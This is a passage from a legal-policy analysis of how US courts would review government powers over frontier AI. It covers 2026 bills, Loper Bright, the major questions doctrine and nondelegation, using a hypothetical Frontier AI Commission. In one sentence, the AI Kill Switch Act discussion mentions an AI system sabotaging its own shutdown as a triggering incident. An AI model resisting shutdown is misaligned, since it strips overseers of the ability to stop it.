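Legion's case faced such a restriction, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's export decisions from the APA's review provisions. A challenger must therefore argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or acted wholly outside its powers, and courts seldom accept the second argument.

### Review clauses in the 2026 bills

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill was in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, which no court could review until a final order followed. The developer could have a hearing before the Commerce Department, where the Secretary would bear the burden of proof. A final order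 would last 90 days and could be renewed. The federal trial court in Washington would review it under the arbitrary-and-capricious test.

For the developer in the running example, 45 days of a six-month halt would cost over $1 billion if the losses build up evenly. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the developer could never challenge it under the APA. The bill preserves claims that the section, or the Secretary's structure or authority, is unconstitutional. A complaint that the Secretary halted one run to punish one company does not fit that wording well, though judges mindful of *Webster* would probably read it broadly enough to cover the complaint. Stays would also be harder to get, because the court could grant one only if it "determines" that the final order is unlawful, whereas judges normally ask whether the challenger is likely to win. A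 defendant in an enforcement suit could not challenge the validity of a final order, as in *Yakus*.

In return, the Act would be the only means by which any official, "including the President", could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and developers could sue over any such restriction imposed another way. That would close much of the gap that *Franklin* leaves, but only for developers. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, so the Secretary could not use the power against a lawful government project.

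Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to switch off an AI system after an incident such as the system sabotaging its own shutdown. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and five days without a response would count as a refusal. It could petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, which would stay in force in the meantime. The clause on judicial review mentions no other challenger. In *Block v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1984), the statute gave milk handlers a way to contest price orders, and the Supreme Court inferred that consumers could not sue. A customer like Legion might therefore be unable to challenge a shutdown order.

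Neither bill lets anyone sue over the Secretary's failure to act. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to review incident reports from developers but make reviewing reports from the public optional. It would, however, allow state attorneys general to opt in and sue developers for breaking its transparency and auditing rules, so states could enforce those rules even if the federal regulator did not.

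Both bills also leave challenges to regulations subject to the general six-year time limit. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), a truck stop that opened in 2018 challenged a 2011 rule on debit card fees, and six justices held that the limit runs from when the rule first injures the plaintiff. A developer founded in 2035 could therefore challenge a computing threshold that Commerce had revised in 2028. Congress could prevent this by setting a deadline that runs from publication, as it did for the wartime price rules.

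## How do courts read an agency's powers since Loper Bright?

A developer that gets into court will usually argue first that Congress never gave the authority the power it used. Since *Loper Bright* ended Chevron deference, judges decide for themselves what the statute means. Sometimes, though, the best reading of a statute is that Congress left the choice to the agency, and courts are still working out how to tell when it did.

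### How Chevron deference ended

The old doctrine came from a dispute over factory permits. The Clean Air Act required a permit to build or modify a "stationary source" of pollution, and the EPA let states treat a whole plant as one source. A company could then add a dirtier machine without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. In 1984 the Supreme Court upheld the EPA's reading and set out a two-step test. A court first had to ask whether Congress had directly addressed the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even one the judges would not have chosen.

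The Court later explained *Chevron* deference as a presumption that Congress, when it leaves an ambiguity, wants the agency to settle it. It mostly limited deference to readings that an agency had adopted after public comment or a formal hearing, and did not extend it to questions of great economic and political significance. The Supreme Court last deferred under *Chevron* in 2016, though lower courts continued to do so.

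The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) arose from a National Marine Fisheries Service rule that required some herring boats to carry observers and pay for them, at up to $710 a day. The cost could cut an owner's annual returns by up to 20 per cent. The statute allowed observers on boats and named three groups that had to pay for them, but Atlantic herring boats were not among them. Two appeals courts upheld the rule by deferring to the Service under *Chevron*. The justices took the cases only to decide what should happen to *Chevron*. They overruled it by six votes to three and sent the cases back to the lower courts without deciding who should pay for the observers.

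Chief Justice Roberts relied on the APA rather than the Constitution. Section 706 requires courts to decide questions of law, and it sets deferential tests only for an agency's findings of fact and policy choices. Roberts took this omission as evidence that courts should not defer to agencies on questions of law. Justice Kagan, dissenting, pointed out that the section does not require courts to decide legal questions without deference, and that the Court had deferred to agencies in several cases of the 1940s. Roberts conceded that the text does not state a standard. He treated the leading 1940s cases as rulings on how a broad term applied to particular facts.

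Chief Justice Roberts also rejected Chevron's presumption that Congress intends agencies to resolve statutory ambiguities. Many ambiguities are accidents of drafting, he wrote, so a judge cannot infer from them whom Congress wanted to decide. He reasoned that every statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress passed it, and that when a court considers an interpretation, "if it is not the best, it is not permissible".

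### What an agency can still rely on

An agency's view of its statute still counts as evidence. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), a court gives that view weight, known as Skidmore respect, according to how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is. Roberts added that an agency's reading may be especially informative when it rests on facts within the agency's expertise, and especially useful when the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed and kept to it. Jacobi and Mickel describe *Skidmore* as having gone from a backup argument to the main way agencies' views reach judges. An AGI authority would therefore have good reason to publish careful readings of its key terms in its first year, but it would have trouble keeping them constant, because after *Slaughter* each new president can replace the people who write them.

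Roberts wrote that a decision upholding a specific agency action under *Chevron* remains a precedent, and that its reliance on *Chevron* is not enough reason to overrule it. This protects many existing regulations but would do little for a new AI regulator, which would have no such rulings.

The most useful passage for a new regulator is the one where Roberts accepted that a statute's best reading may be that the agency has discretion. Congress sometimes expressly authorizes an agency to define a term. In one of his examples, companies must report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines that phrase in its regulations. Other statutes let an agency fill in the details of a scheme, or use words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" that leave it flexibility. The judge then decides how far the discretion extends and checks that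 the agency reasoned properly within it, as in *State Farm*.

This passage leaves room for much of what *Chevron* protected. Sohoni observes in *Chevron's Legacy* that none of the statutes Roberts cited uses a set formula for delegating power. She expects the two sides to push for opposite readings of the decision, and quotes Thomas Merrill, another administrative law scholar, who thinks its effect depends on how broadly the Court defines such delegations.

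### Kagan's objection

Kagan thought judges would do this work badly. Her examples of questions that *Chevron* had left to agencies included when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" and whether the grey squirrels of Washington State are a "distinct" population. A judge might manage to answer such questions, but an agency has staff scientists who know the subject, understands how the parts of a complicated programme fit together, and answers to a president whom voters can remove.

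At oral argument in January 2024, Justice Kagan used a future AI law as an example. She said Congress could hardly see a week ahead on the subject, so it would know it was leaving gaps, and she doubted it would want courts to fill them.

Roberts replied that judges handle technical statutes all the time, with help from the parties and from the agency's own explanation. That is a fair answer for many disputes, but it is less convincing when the technology a statute describes changes every few months and its words do not, because a judge must then ask what Congress meant by a term in circumstances no member had imagined. Kagan's point about accountability is weaker for an insulated authority, which would not answer to a president in the way she described. *Slaughter* has made her point stronger for American agencies, since nearly all of them now answer to the president.

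### The order in which lower courts decide

*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (2026), by Federico Holm and James Goodwin, examines how judges apply *Loper Bright*. It was published by the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours strong regulation. Holm and Goodwin found no settled method, and some courts were much more thorough than others, but together the decisions suggest a rough sequence of questions.

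1. Did a court already settle the meaning of this term under *Chevron*? If so, its ruling normally stands.
2. Is the term ambiguous? If it has only one fair meaning, the court applies that meaning.
3. Did Congress give the agency discretion over the term? If so, the court checks the limits of the discretion and the agency's reasoning.
4. If Congress did not, what is the best reading? The court uses dictionaries, the rest of the statute, its history and, where it helps, the agency's view.

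Judges disagree about when to consider the agency's view. In an immigration case, a panel gave *Skidmore* respect to an appeals board's conclusion that a man's convictions were "crimes of moral turpitude". In dissent, Judge Bumatay accused the panel of reviving *Chevron* under another name, because it had turned to the board's conclusion before working out the best reading for itself.

Courts have more trouble with discretion, as the D.C. Circuit's *Hospital Menonita de Guayama, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2026) shows. The Board had ruled in 2011 that a buyer that keeps most of a business's staff must bargain with the existing union for up to a year, whether or not most workers still support it. A hospital's new owner had evidence that a majority in each of five groups of employees had rejected their union, but the Board refused to consider it. The court upheld the Board in 2024,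 but the Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of *Loper Bright*, and on 21 July 2026 a new panel struck down the rule, 2–1.

Judge Rao, writing for the majority, reasoned that the National Labor Relations Act lets workers choose a union by majority and bars new elections only in the year after a valid election. She concluded that the Board could not add another such period, even if its rule was sensible policy. Judge Randolph dissented. He argued that Congress had entrusted the Board with developing national labour policy, and that the Supreme Court had upheld Board rules on that basis without mentioning *Chevron*, even while *Chevron* was in force.

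Both judges accepted that an agency may choose among policies within the limits Congress set. They disagreed about where those limits lay, and the Board's opinion on that question had no special authority. An AGI authority whose statute gave it a broad mission and a few specific restrictions would face the same kind of argument.

### Reading "unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm"

The hypothetical Frontier AI Commission may suspend "development of any AI system that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm". Its order to the developer took effect immediately, without a formal hearing or public comment, so it might not have received *Chevron* deference even before 2024. Suppose, so that *Chevron* would fully apply, that the Commission had earlier defined those terms in a rule after taking public comments.

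The word "unreasonable" would probably produce the same result under either doctrine. Under *Chevron*, a court would have accepted any sensible account of how much risk is too much. The word closely resembles "reasonable", which Roberts listed in *Loper Bright* among the terms that leave an agency flexibility, so a court would now ask only whether the Commission had considered the relevant factors and explained its decision. But in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the EPA could not ignore cost when deciding whether regulating power plants was "appropriate", another flexible term. A developer could similarly argue that the Commission must weigh a system's benefits before calling its risk unreasonable.

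*Loper Bright* could change the outcome on "catastrophic harm." Suppose the tests showed that the system could shut down payment networks for a week, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in losses but few deaths, and that the Commission's rule counted economic losses of that size as catastrophic. Under *Chevron* the Commission would probably have won, because the phrase is ambiguous and the Commission's reading is permissible. Now the judge would have to choose the better reading. The developer would argue that the ordinary meaning is mass death, and that Congress could easily have mentioned economic damage, as the draft bill that Anthropic circulated does. The Commission would argue that people commonly call financial crashes catastrophic. Either could win, and appeals courts in different regions could disagree for years.

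The developer could also rely on the word "poses" and argue that a half-trained model on its own servers endangers nobody yet. The old doctrine would have let the Commission count the risk from the finished system. A judge reading the statute alone would probably agree with the Commission, since a power to stop development would mean little if the danger had to exist already.

A change of president would matter more. A new majority on the Commission might redefine "catastrophic" to require a million deaths, which would free the developer. *Chevron* allowed such reversals, and the case itself concerned the EPA's changed reading of "stationary source". Since *Loper Bright*, the word has one meaning whoever is in office, and a reading that conflicts with the agency's earlier one carries less weight. A rival company with standing might well persuade a court to strike down the new definition.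 After an appeals court ruled for the Sierra Club and against the EPA in a case about smog in Detroit, E&E News' *Chevron’s demise buoyed a Sierra Club win in Detroit smog case* reported that the end of deference may have helped the environmental group at least marginally.

### Why drafting decides so much

Congress could settle most of these disputes in advance by writing "catastrophic harm, as the Commission defines that term by rule" into the statute, which would follow the nuclear example almost word for word. A judge would still check that the definition stayed within the ordinary limits of the phrase and that the Commission had given reasons, but would no longer look for one best meaning. A phrase such as "in the judgment of the Commission" would have a similar effect, and Roberts cited a water pollution law with wording of this kind.

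Such wording would let one president's commissioners define catastrophe broadly enough to threaten almost any company, and the next president's define it so narrowly that the power lapsed. A drafter who distrusts presidents might prefer to define the term in the statute and accept that the definition will become outdated. A sensible compromise would set a core definition in the statute, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money, and let the Commission add further harms by rule.

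Lists and exceptions also need care, because judges may treat them as complete. The House version of the Sanders–Casar bill would let an official adjust its 10²⁵-operation threshold every year. If the final law said no more than that, then under Judge Rao's reasoning the official could change the number but probably could not replace computing power with a test of what a model can do.

Congress might even be able to restore deference for one agency. Judge Randolph's dissent called the criticism of *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* "unfounded" because section 706 did not apply in *Chevron*. The Clean Air Act has its own review clause, which displaces section 706. Heinzerling's *Does Loper Bright Apply to the Clean Air Act* makes a related argument. The clause covers 21 kinds of air pollution rules and omits the words Roberts emphasised, so she thinks it reasonable to conclude that Congress approved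 the deference the D.C. Circuit was already giving when the clause became law in 1977.

On this logic, an AI statute could have a review clause telling courts to accept the authority's reasonable readings, but this would be risky. Justice Thomas wrote separately in *Loper Bright* that *Chevron* deference violates the Constitution, and he agreed with Justice Gorsuch that the Court should not overlook the constitutional defects. If he is right, no review clause could cure the problem. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Hospital Menonita Dissent Demonstrates Why Loper Bright Must be Constitutionalized* argues for basing the whole doctrine on the Constitution. Expressly giving the authority power to define particular terms is safer, because all six justices in the majority accepted such grants of power within constitutional limits.

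### What has changed in the results

The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era* (2026) found 91 federal decisions that applied *Loper Bright* in substance during the first 14 months after the ruling. Agencies won the argument over the statute's meaning in 57 per cent of them, compared with roughly 70 per cent historically under *Chevron*. They did best when the judge found that Congress meant to give them discretion, and worst when the judge thought the text was clear. Whether the judge applied the *Skidmore* factors made no appreciable difference.

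The 13-point fall is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Even in a random sample of 91 decisions, chance alone could move the figure by about ten points in either direction. This sample is not random, because companies choose which cases to bring, and they may have brought bolder ones after 2024. *Chevron* also protected agencies less than its reputation suggests. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), a survey of appeals from 2020 and 2021 found that courts decided about 40 per cent at *Chevron*'s first step, where agencies won only about a third of the time.

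Craig (2025), in *Loper Bright's First Six Months*, found that lower courts invalidated new rules almost 84 per cent of the time but treated other agency decisions, especially orders, less harshly. She noted that many of the rules would have been vulnerable anyway and that six months is a short period. If the pattern lasted, an AGI authority would find a computing threshold, which is a rule, harder to defend than an order to suspend one company's project.

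Other observers see less change. A Department of Justice attorney, whose department defends agencies in court, said in January 2026 that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes (Lucero, *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*, 2026). In *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright*, Gluck et al. found that the ruling had not yet substantially unsettled health law and was absent from many of the major cases. Sohoni cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's guess that a rise in invalidations of three or four per cent would be surprisingly small and one of 30 or 40 per cent shockingly large; the Center's figure falls between the two.

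The Center interprets the drop as a significant increase in second-guessing by judges, while the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) presents the same drop as the correction that *Loper Bright* was meant to bring.

### Deference on technical judgement

*Loper Bright* did not change the deference courts give to an agency's findings and predictions. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a remote part of Utah, after an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit faulted the study for neglecting the effects of extra drilling and refining elsewhere. All eight justices who took part ruled for the Board. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that courts should defer substantially to an agency's choices about the depth and breadth of such a study,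 as long as those choices are reasonable.

Kavanaugh also said that courts read statutes without deference. In the hospital case, Judge Rao quoted that line, and Judge Randolph quoted one on discretion from the same opinion, under which a court asks only whether the agency's decision was "reasonable and reasonably explained".

The Frontier AI Commission would have wide latitude to decide whether a test shows that a system could help someone make a pandemic virus, because that is a technical finding, but whether such help counts as "catastrophic harm" is a question of law. Developers' lawyers would try to turn as many technical disputes as possible into legal ones, and some disputes could be classed as either, such as whether a fine-tuned copy of a model is a new "AI system". *Seven County* also concerned a law that requires agencies to study environmental effects but never forbids a project,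 so a judge might review an order that costs one company $5 billion more closely.

### When the government changes its mind in court

In 2026 the government's change of position in a pending case raised a complication that *Loper Bright* did not address. In November 2025 the D.C. Circuit had upheld the Energy Department's efficiency standards for gas furnaces and commercial water heaters. The statute forbids standards that remove a distinct "performance characteristic" from the market, and two of the three judges held that Congress had given the Department "a degree of discretion" over what that means. Industry groups told the Supreme Court that the judges should have interpreted the phrase themselves. By then, under a new president, the government's lawyers agreed with the industry that the standards rested on a mistaken reading. On 8 June 2026 the justices vacated the ruling and told the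 D.C. Circuit to reconsider it in light of the government's new position, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. They did not mention *Loper Bright* or give any other reason, and the standards stay in force for now.

On 26 June the D.C. Circuit refused a similar request. The EPA had tightened its limit on fine soot from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre in 2024, and after the hearing the new administration asked the judges to vacate the rule. They unanimously upheld it. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, described this as a refusal to let the government change a regulation without the proper procedure. Kevin Minoli, a former acting general counsel of the EPA, warned in Alston & Bird's *Kevin Minoli Quoted in Politico Pro on Loper Bright Ruling* (2026) that some people wrongly take *Loper Bright* to mean that agencies have no authority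 where a statute is ambiguous.

A president who disliked an AI threshold could try the same tactic, since he would control both the authority and the lawyers defending it. If a court agreed to vacate the threshold, it would disappear without public comment or the reasons that *State Farm* requires. Judges' duty to find a statute's best meaning themselves offers some protection, because they would not have to accept the government's new reading either.

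The Supreme Court also has a case pending on how far courts must follow the U.S. Sentencing Commission's commentary on its own sentencing guidelines. *Loper Bright* dealt with statutes. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Court kept a limited form of deference to agencies' readings of their own regulations. An AGI authority would issue a lot of guidance on its own regulations, such as how to count the computing power a developer used, and a ruling against the Sentencing Commission could weaken that guidance.

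### Alarmed and relaxed readings for AI

AI is a strong example for those who share Kagan's alarm. Terms such as "model", "training" and "deployment" could shift in meaning within a few years of a statute's passage, and an agency that can no longer update its reading may have to wait for Congress. Judges without technical training would fill the gaps and would sometimes disagree, as the conflicting readings of "manipulate" in the litigation over the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic suggest. Some critics go further and call Loper Bright a judicial power grab.

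On a relaxed reading, Congress can still delegate as many of these choices as it likes, within constitutional limits, and most disputes over an AI order would concern evidence, on which courts still defer. This reading is more persuasive for a new statute. Drafters now know the rule, agencies seem to do best where judges find a delegation, according to the Center's figures, and an authority with express power to define its terms would have lost little under Loper Bright.

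Regulators who must rely on older laws are in a worse position. Before Loper Bright, an official who read the Defense Production Act of 1950 broadly to license training runs could have asked a court to defer to that reading if the text was ambiguous. Now he would have to persuade the judge that the best reading of the Act allows him to license AI.

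## When would the major questions doctrine stop an AI rule?

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to use powers of vast economic or political significance. An official who tried to license AI under the Defense Production Act might therefore need more than the most natural reading of the statute. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), which struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs, the Supreme Court justices argued at length over how clear the authorisation must be and whether the doctrine applies to foreign affairs. The doctrine is a far greater risk for a regulator that relies on old or vague laws than for one whose statute names its powers.

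### Powers the Court refused to find

In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided that nicotine was a drug and cigarettes were devices for delivering it, and restricted sales and advertising to minors. The definitions in its statute were broad enough to cover nicotine and cigarettes. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000), the Court ruled against the agency anyway, by five votes to four. The FDA had told Congress for decades that it had no power over tobacco, and Congress had passed several laws on cigarettes in the meantime. Justice O'Connor wrote for the majority that Congress would not have delegated so large a decision in such cryptic language.

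The Court used similar reasoning four times in under two years against the Biden administration. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had banned evictions in most of the country under a 1944 law authorizing rules "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the justices let landlords resume evictions. A public health agency was regulating housing, which it had never done under that law. The Court took the nearly $50 billion Congress had provided in rent relief as a rough measure of the ban's economic impact.

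In *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022), the Court blocked a rule that would have made 84 million workers get a Covid vaccine or take weekly tests. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) relied on its power to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions". The Court said that the agency sets standards for workplaces, not for public health in general, and had adopted nothing similar in half a century. On the same day, in *Biden v. Missouri*, five justices allowed a vaccine rule for staff at hospitals and other facilities that take federal health money. That statute did not mention vaccines either, but the government had long told hospitals how to protect patients from infection.

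The EPA had traditionally set limits for power plants by asking how each plant could run more cleanly. In 2015 it read "best system of emission reduction" to include moving electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power. Chief Justice Roberts's majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) rejected this reading because the agency had claimed a power to restructure an industry under a little-used part of the Clean Air Act, after Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a similar programme. It was the first majority opinion to use the name "major questions doctrine".

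In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Secretary of Education had cancelled $430 billion of student debt under a law that let him "waive or modify" loan rules in a national emergency. The Court rejected the government's argument that the purpose of such a law is to give officials room to deal with the unforeseen.

The same six justices formed the majority in all four cases, which is one reason critics saw the doctrine as a tool against Democratic presidents.

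### The signs of a major question

Judges first ask whether the question is major, based on the money involved and the political controversy. They are more skeptical if Congress has considered giving the agency the power and declined. No threshold exists, but the Court has counted "billions of dollars in compliance costs" as significant, so a single order costing an AI developer $5 billion might qualify. A critic in The Daily Signal's *Conservative Justices Wrestle With Distinction Between Presidential and Bureaucratic Authority* asked, "Is everything a major question?", complaining that most national policy is expensive.

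If the question is major, judges look for signs of whether Congress authorised the power clearly. Justice Kavanaugh listed four in the tariff case, which Justices Gorsuch and Barrett had also identified in earlier opinions:

- An old law put to a new use. OSHA's statute was 40 years older than the pandemic.
- The agency's own history. The Court gives weight to a reading that an agency has held for a long time, and grows suspicious of a power that nobody has used before.
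- Expertise. The CDC knew about disease but not about landlords.
- Obscure wording. The Court has said that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes", meaning that it does not put great powers in minor provisions.

Gorsuch added that these signs are not a complete list. An agency can act within its field and still lose if it bases its power on general words that nobody had read that way for decades.

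### The tariff case

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs on nearly every country. The rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 per cent at one point. On 20 February 2026 the Court held 6–3 that the Act does not authorise tariffs.

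Only three justices relied on the major questions doctrine to reach that result. Roberts, joined by Gorsuch and Barrett, noted that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in nearly fifty years. When Congress delegates the power to tax imports, it says "duty" and usually caps the rate or the duration. The government had boasted that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion and support trade deals worth $15 trillion, and Roberts cited these figures as evidence that the question was major. He also refused to exempt emergency laws from the doctrine. Dozens of emergencies declared under IEEPA are still in force, including the first, from the Iranian hostage crisis.

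Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that the tariffs were unlawful but thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough to show it. They joined the part of Roberts' opinion that asked what "regulate" normally means. The government could not name a statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. The sections on major questions are not the opinion of the Court (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

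Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, dissented. He supports the doctrine but thought the law clearly authorised the tariffs, because President Nixon had defended a 10 per cent tariff in 1971 under an earlier law with the same wording. Six justices therefore accept the doctrine in some form, though only three applied it against the tariffs.

Justices who accept the major questions doctrine also disagree about what it is. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that Congress must speak specifically before a court will find that it granted an extraordinary power. Barrett treats it as part of reading a text in context, so "less obvious" clues can be enough. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, observed that four separate opinions embraced the doctrine in different ways. If an AI regulator's statute is loosely worded, the outcome could well depend on which view the court takes.

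Gorsuch pointed out that Kagan's side had read broad statutory language generously under Democratic presidents and narrowly under a Republican one. The dissenters had done the reverse. Only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett applied the major questions doctrine to presidents of both parties.

### Is national security an exception?

Eight months before the tariff decision, Kavanaugh argued in a separate opinion in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a case about telephone subsidies, that the doctrine "does not translate" to national security and foreign policy. The New Republic, which quoted the phrase, thought he had done the Trump administration a favour. Kavanaugh reasoned that the doctrine rests on a guess about what Congress wants. He thinks Congress usually keeps big domestic decisions for itself but deliberately writes broad security laws because it cannot foresee the threats.

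In the tariff case, Kavanaugh also cited two precedents that he thought would have been decided differently under the doctrine. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress authorised "necessary and appropriate force" without mentioning detention, and in *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004) the Court accepted that this allowed the military to hold an American citizen captured with the Taliban. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court let President Reagan suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran, although it admitted that no statute specifically authorised him to do so.

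Roberts's reply covered only tariffs. The Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose them in peacetime, so a president cannot claim flexibility in using a power he does not have. Roberts left open whether the doctrine applies to other foreign affairs powers. Gorsuch went further and argued that the doctrine should weaken only where the president has some constitutional power of his own, such as command of the armed forces. He thought both of Kavanaugh's precedents fit that description. He also objected that almost anything can serve a foreign policy purpose. Climate change and Covid were global problems, and the Court applied the doctrine to rules on both.

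Kavanaugh then counted six justices who would not apply the doctrine in foreign affairs, because three do not recognise it at all and the three dissenters would not use it in that area. He called it an open question whether the doctrine applies there, and The Volokh Conspiracy said he had the better argument.

The exception could decide an AGI case because the government would almost certainly describe AGI as a matter of national security. Suppose a president cited a broadly worded defence statute to order an American company to stop a training run. Under Gorsuch's test, the doctrine would probably apply, since a president has no constitutional power of his own to regulate private business at home. Truman lost the steel case on much the same ground during the Korean War. If Kavanaugh's count holds, however, most justices would read the defence statute without any presumption against the president.

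That would not guarantee him a win, because Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson also ruled against the tariffs. It is also unclear whether Kavanaugh would extend his exception so far. He stressed that tariffs fall on foreign goods and not on goods made in America, and a training run in Texas is more like American goods. The exception fits export controls on AI models much better. It fits a military AGI project better still, because even Gorsuch's test would favour the president there.

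### Three legal bases for an AI rule

An old statute stretched to cover AI is the weakest basis for a broad power, though it may support a narrow one. President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on the Defense Production Act to require companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their security measures and safety test results to the Commerce Department. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and no court ruled on the reporting requirement.

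The reporting rule for AI developers would probably have survived a major questions challenge. The Defense Production Act lets the president require reports that he needs to administer it, and the government had long used this power to survey companies in defence supply chains. The rule would have required a few firms to fill in forms. A developer would have done better to argue, on ordinary statutory grounds, that safety tests on a chatbot have little to do with administering a law about defence production.

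Licensing AI under the same Act would be harder to defend. The Act also lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary for national defence, and an official might argue that data centres are facilities. But the government would be using a 1950 law to control a new industry, in a way nobody had tried, at a cost of many billions, while bills to license AI were still in committee. Nearly every sign would count against the government, so it would need Kavanaugh's exception to win. Mark and Scher suggested in 2025 that emergency powers might allow the government to restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency. Relying on those powers looks less safe after the tariff ruling, at least for a purely domestic project. IEEPA still allows a president to prohibit transactions, but only those involving property in which a foreigner has an interest.

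If Congress passed a broad statute telling an AI authority to "take such measures as are necessary to ensure that advanced AI is safe", Kavanaugh's four signs would mostly favour the authority. The law would be new, AI would be the authority's field, and the provision would be central to the statute. Barrett might be satisfied as well. But Gorsuch would object that "safe" is as general as OSHA's "safe and healthful", and Roberts might agree if the authority used the phrase to close down a large part of the industry. *Biden v. Missouri* is the best precedent for the authority, but health officials in that case could point to years of similar rules, which a new body would not have. The authority's position would also weaken with time, because a power it first claimed in the statute's fifteenth year would look like an old law put to new use.

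An AI rule is much safer if the statute names the power the agency is using. Roberts asked for "clear congressional authorization", and Gorsuch said this did not require magic words. In 2026, he would have accepted a statute that said "tariff", "duty" or "tax on imported goods".

The hypothetical Frontier AI Commission has a statute of this kind, which expressly allows it to suspend development. The developer could argue that its $5 billion loss makes the question major, but Congress named both the action and the conditions for it. Every group of justices in the tariff case would probably reject the argument, and the dispute would then be about the evidence and the ordinary meaning of words such as "catastrophic".

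The doctrine would still limit how else the Commission could use this power. If it decided that mass unemployment is a catastrophic harm and suspended systems that replace office workers, it would probably lose in court, because it would be settling one of the largest economic questions in the country under a law that reads like a safety law. An order to hand a copy of the model to the government would fail too, because the statute does not mention that power.

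It is harder to predict whether the doctrine would block a two-year halt to all training above some size. The statute's phrase "any AI system" arguably covers it, but developers would compare it to the EPA's attempt to move from cleaning up individual plants to changing the whole industry. The Commission would answer that the Clean Air Act never mentioned closing coal plants, whereas its statute expressly mentions stopping development. That is a good answer, but a drafter who wants the Commission to have this power should make it more explicit, for example by writing "any AI system or class of systems".

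### How much power Congress may give away

The major questions doctrine concerns whether Congress delegated a power. The nondelegation doctrine is a separate constitutional rule about whether Congress may delegate it, and requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its choices. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking such a principle only in 1935. One of those statutes let the president ban shipments of certain oil without saying when he should.

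The Supreme Court had a chance to tighten the rule in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telephone companies a share of their revenue, 25.2 per cent in the first quarter of 2022, to subsidise service for rural and poor customers. A conservative group argued that Congress had given away its taxing power, and the Fifth Circuit agreed. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Feldman (2025) noted in *Federal agencies notch a win from Supreme Court* that Kagan's majority included Roberts, Kavanaugh and Barrett. Kagan found enough guidance in the statute, which limits the subsidies to services that are, for example, essential to education, public health or public safety.

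The Frontier AI Commission would pass this test easily because its standard, "unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm," gives more direction than the "public interest" standard for broadcasting licences, which the Court upheld in 1943. A statute that let the authority suspend any project "as it sees fit" would be riskier, since it would supply no principle.

The case also matters for an authority that relies on outside evaluators, as several AI bills propose. A private company calculates the projections the FCC uses to set its charge, and the challengers called that an unlawful delegation to a private party. SCOTUSblog reports that Kagan rejected the claim because the FCC approves the figures and is "in control". An AGI authority could therefore let private laboratories run its tests, but it would need to make the final decision itself and be able to show that it did.

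Few lawyers now expect the Court to revive the nondelegation doctrine in a strong form. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, Kavanaugh wrote in *Consumers' Research* that the end of Chevron deference and the rise of the major questions doctrine had "substantially mitigated" his worries about broad delegations. His opinion probably ended the effort, according to AEI's *Surprise! USF Decision Signals Admin Law Revolution* (2025), and the administrative law blog Notice & Comment added that nobody had found a workable replacement for the old test. Thomas still wants a stricter limit, but only on rules that touch life, liberty or property. As Gorsuch describes this theory, Congress could delegate control of foreign trade without any limit but would still face limits on delegating power over domestic commerce, so an AI export ban would be safer than a domestic licence.

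### Does the doctrine help Congress or tie its hands?

Gorsuch defended the doctrine in the tariff decision, arguing that legislation is slow because many people have to agree, and that laws made that way last, so people can plan around them. He also warned, as he later did in *Slaughter*, that Congress struggles to take a power back from a president. This argument is strong for AI. A decision to let the government stop a private company from building something, possibly for years, should be made by elected members of Congress who debate it in public. The doctrine also protects developers from a president who searches old statutes for powers to use against them.

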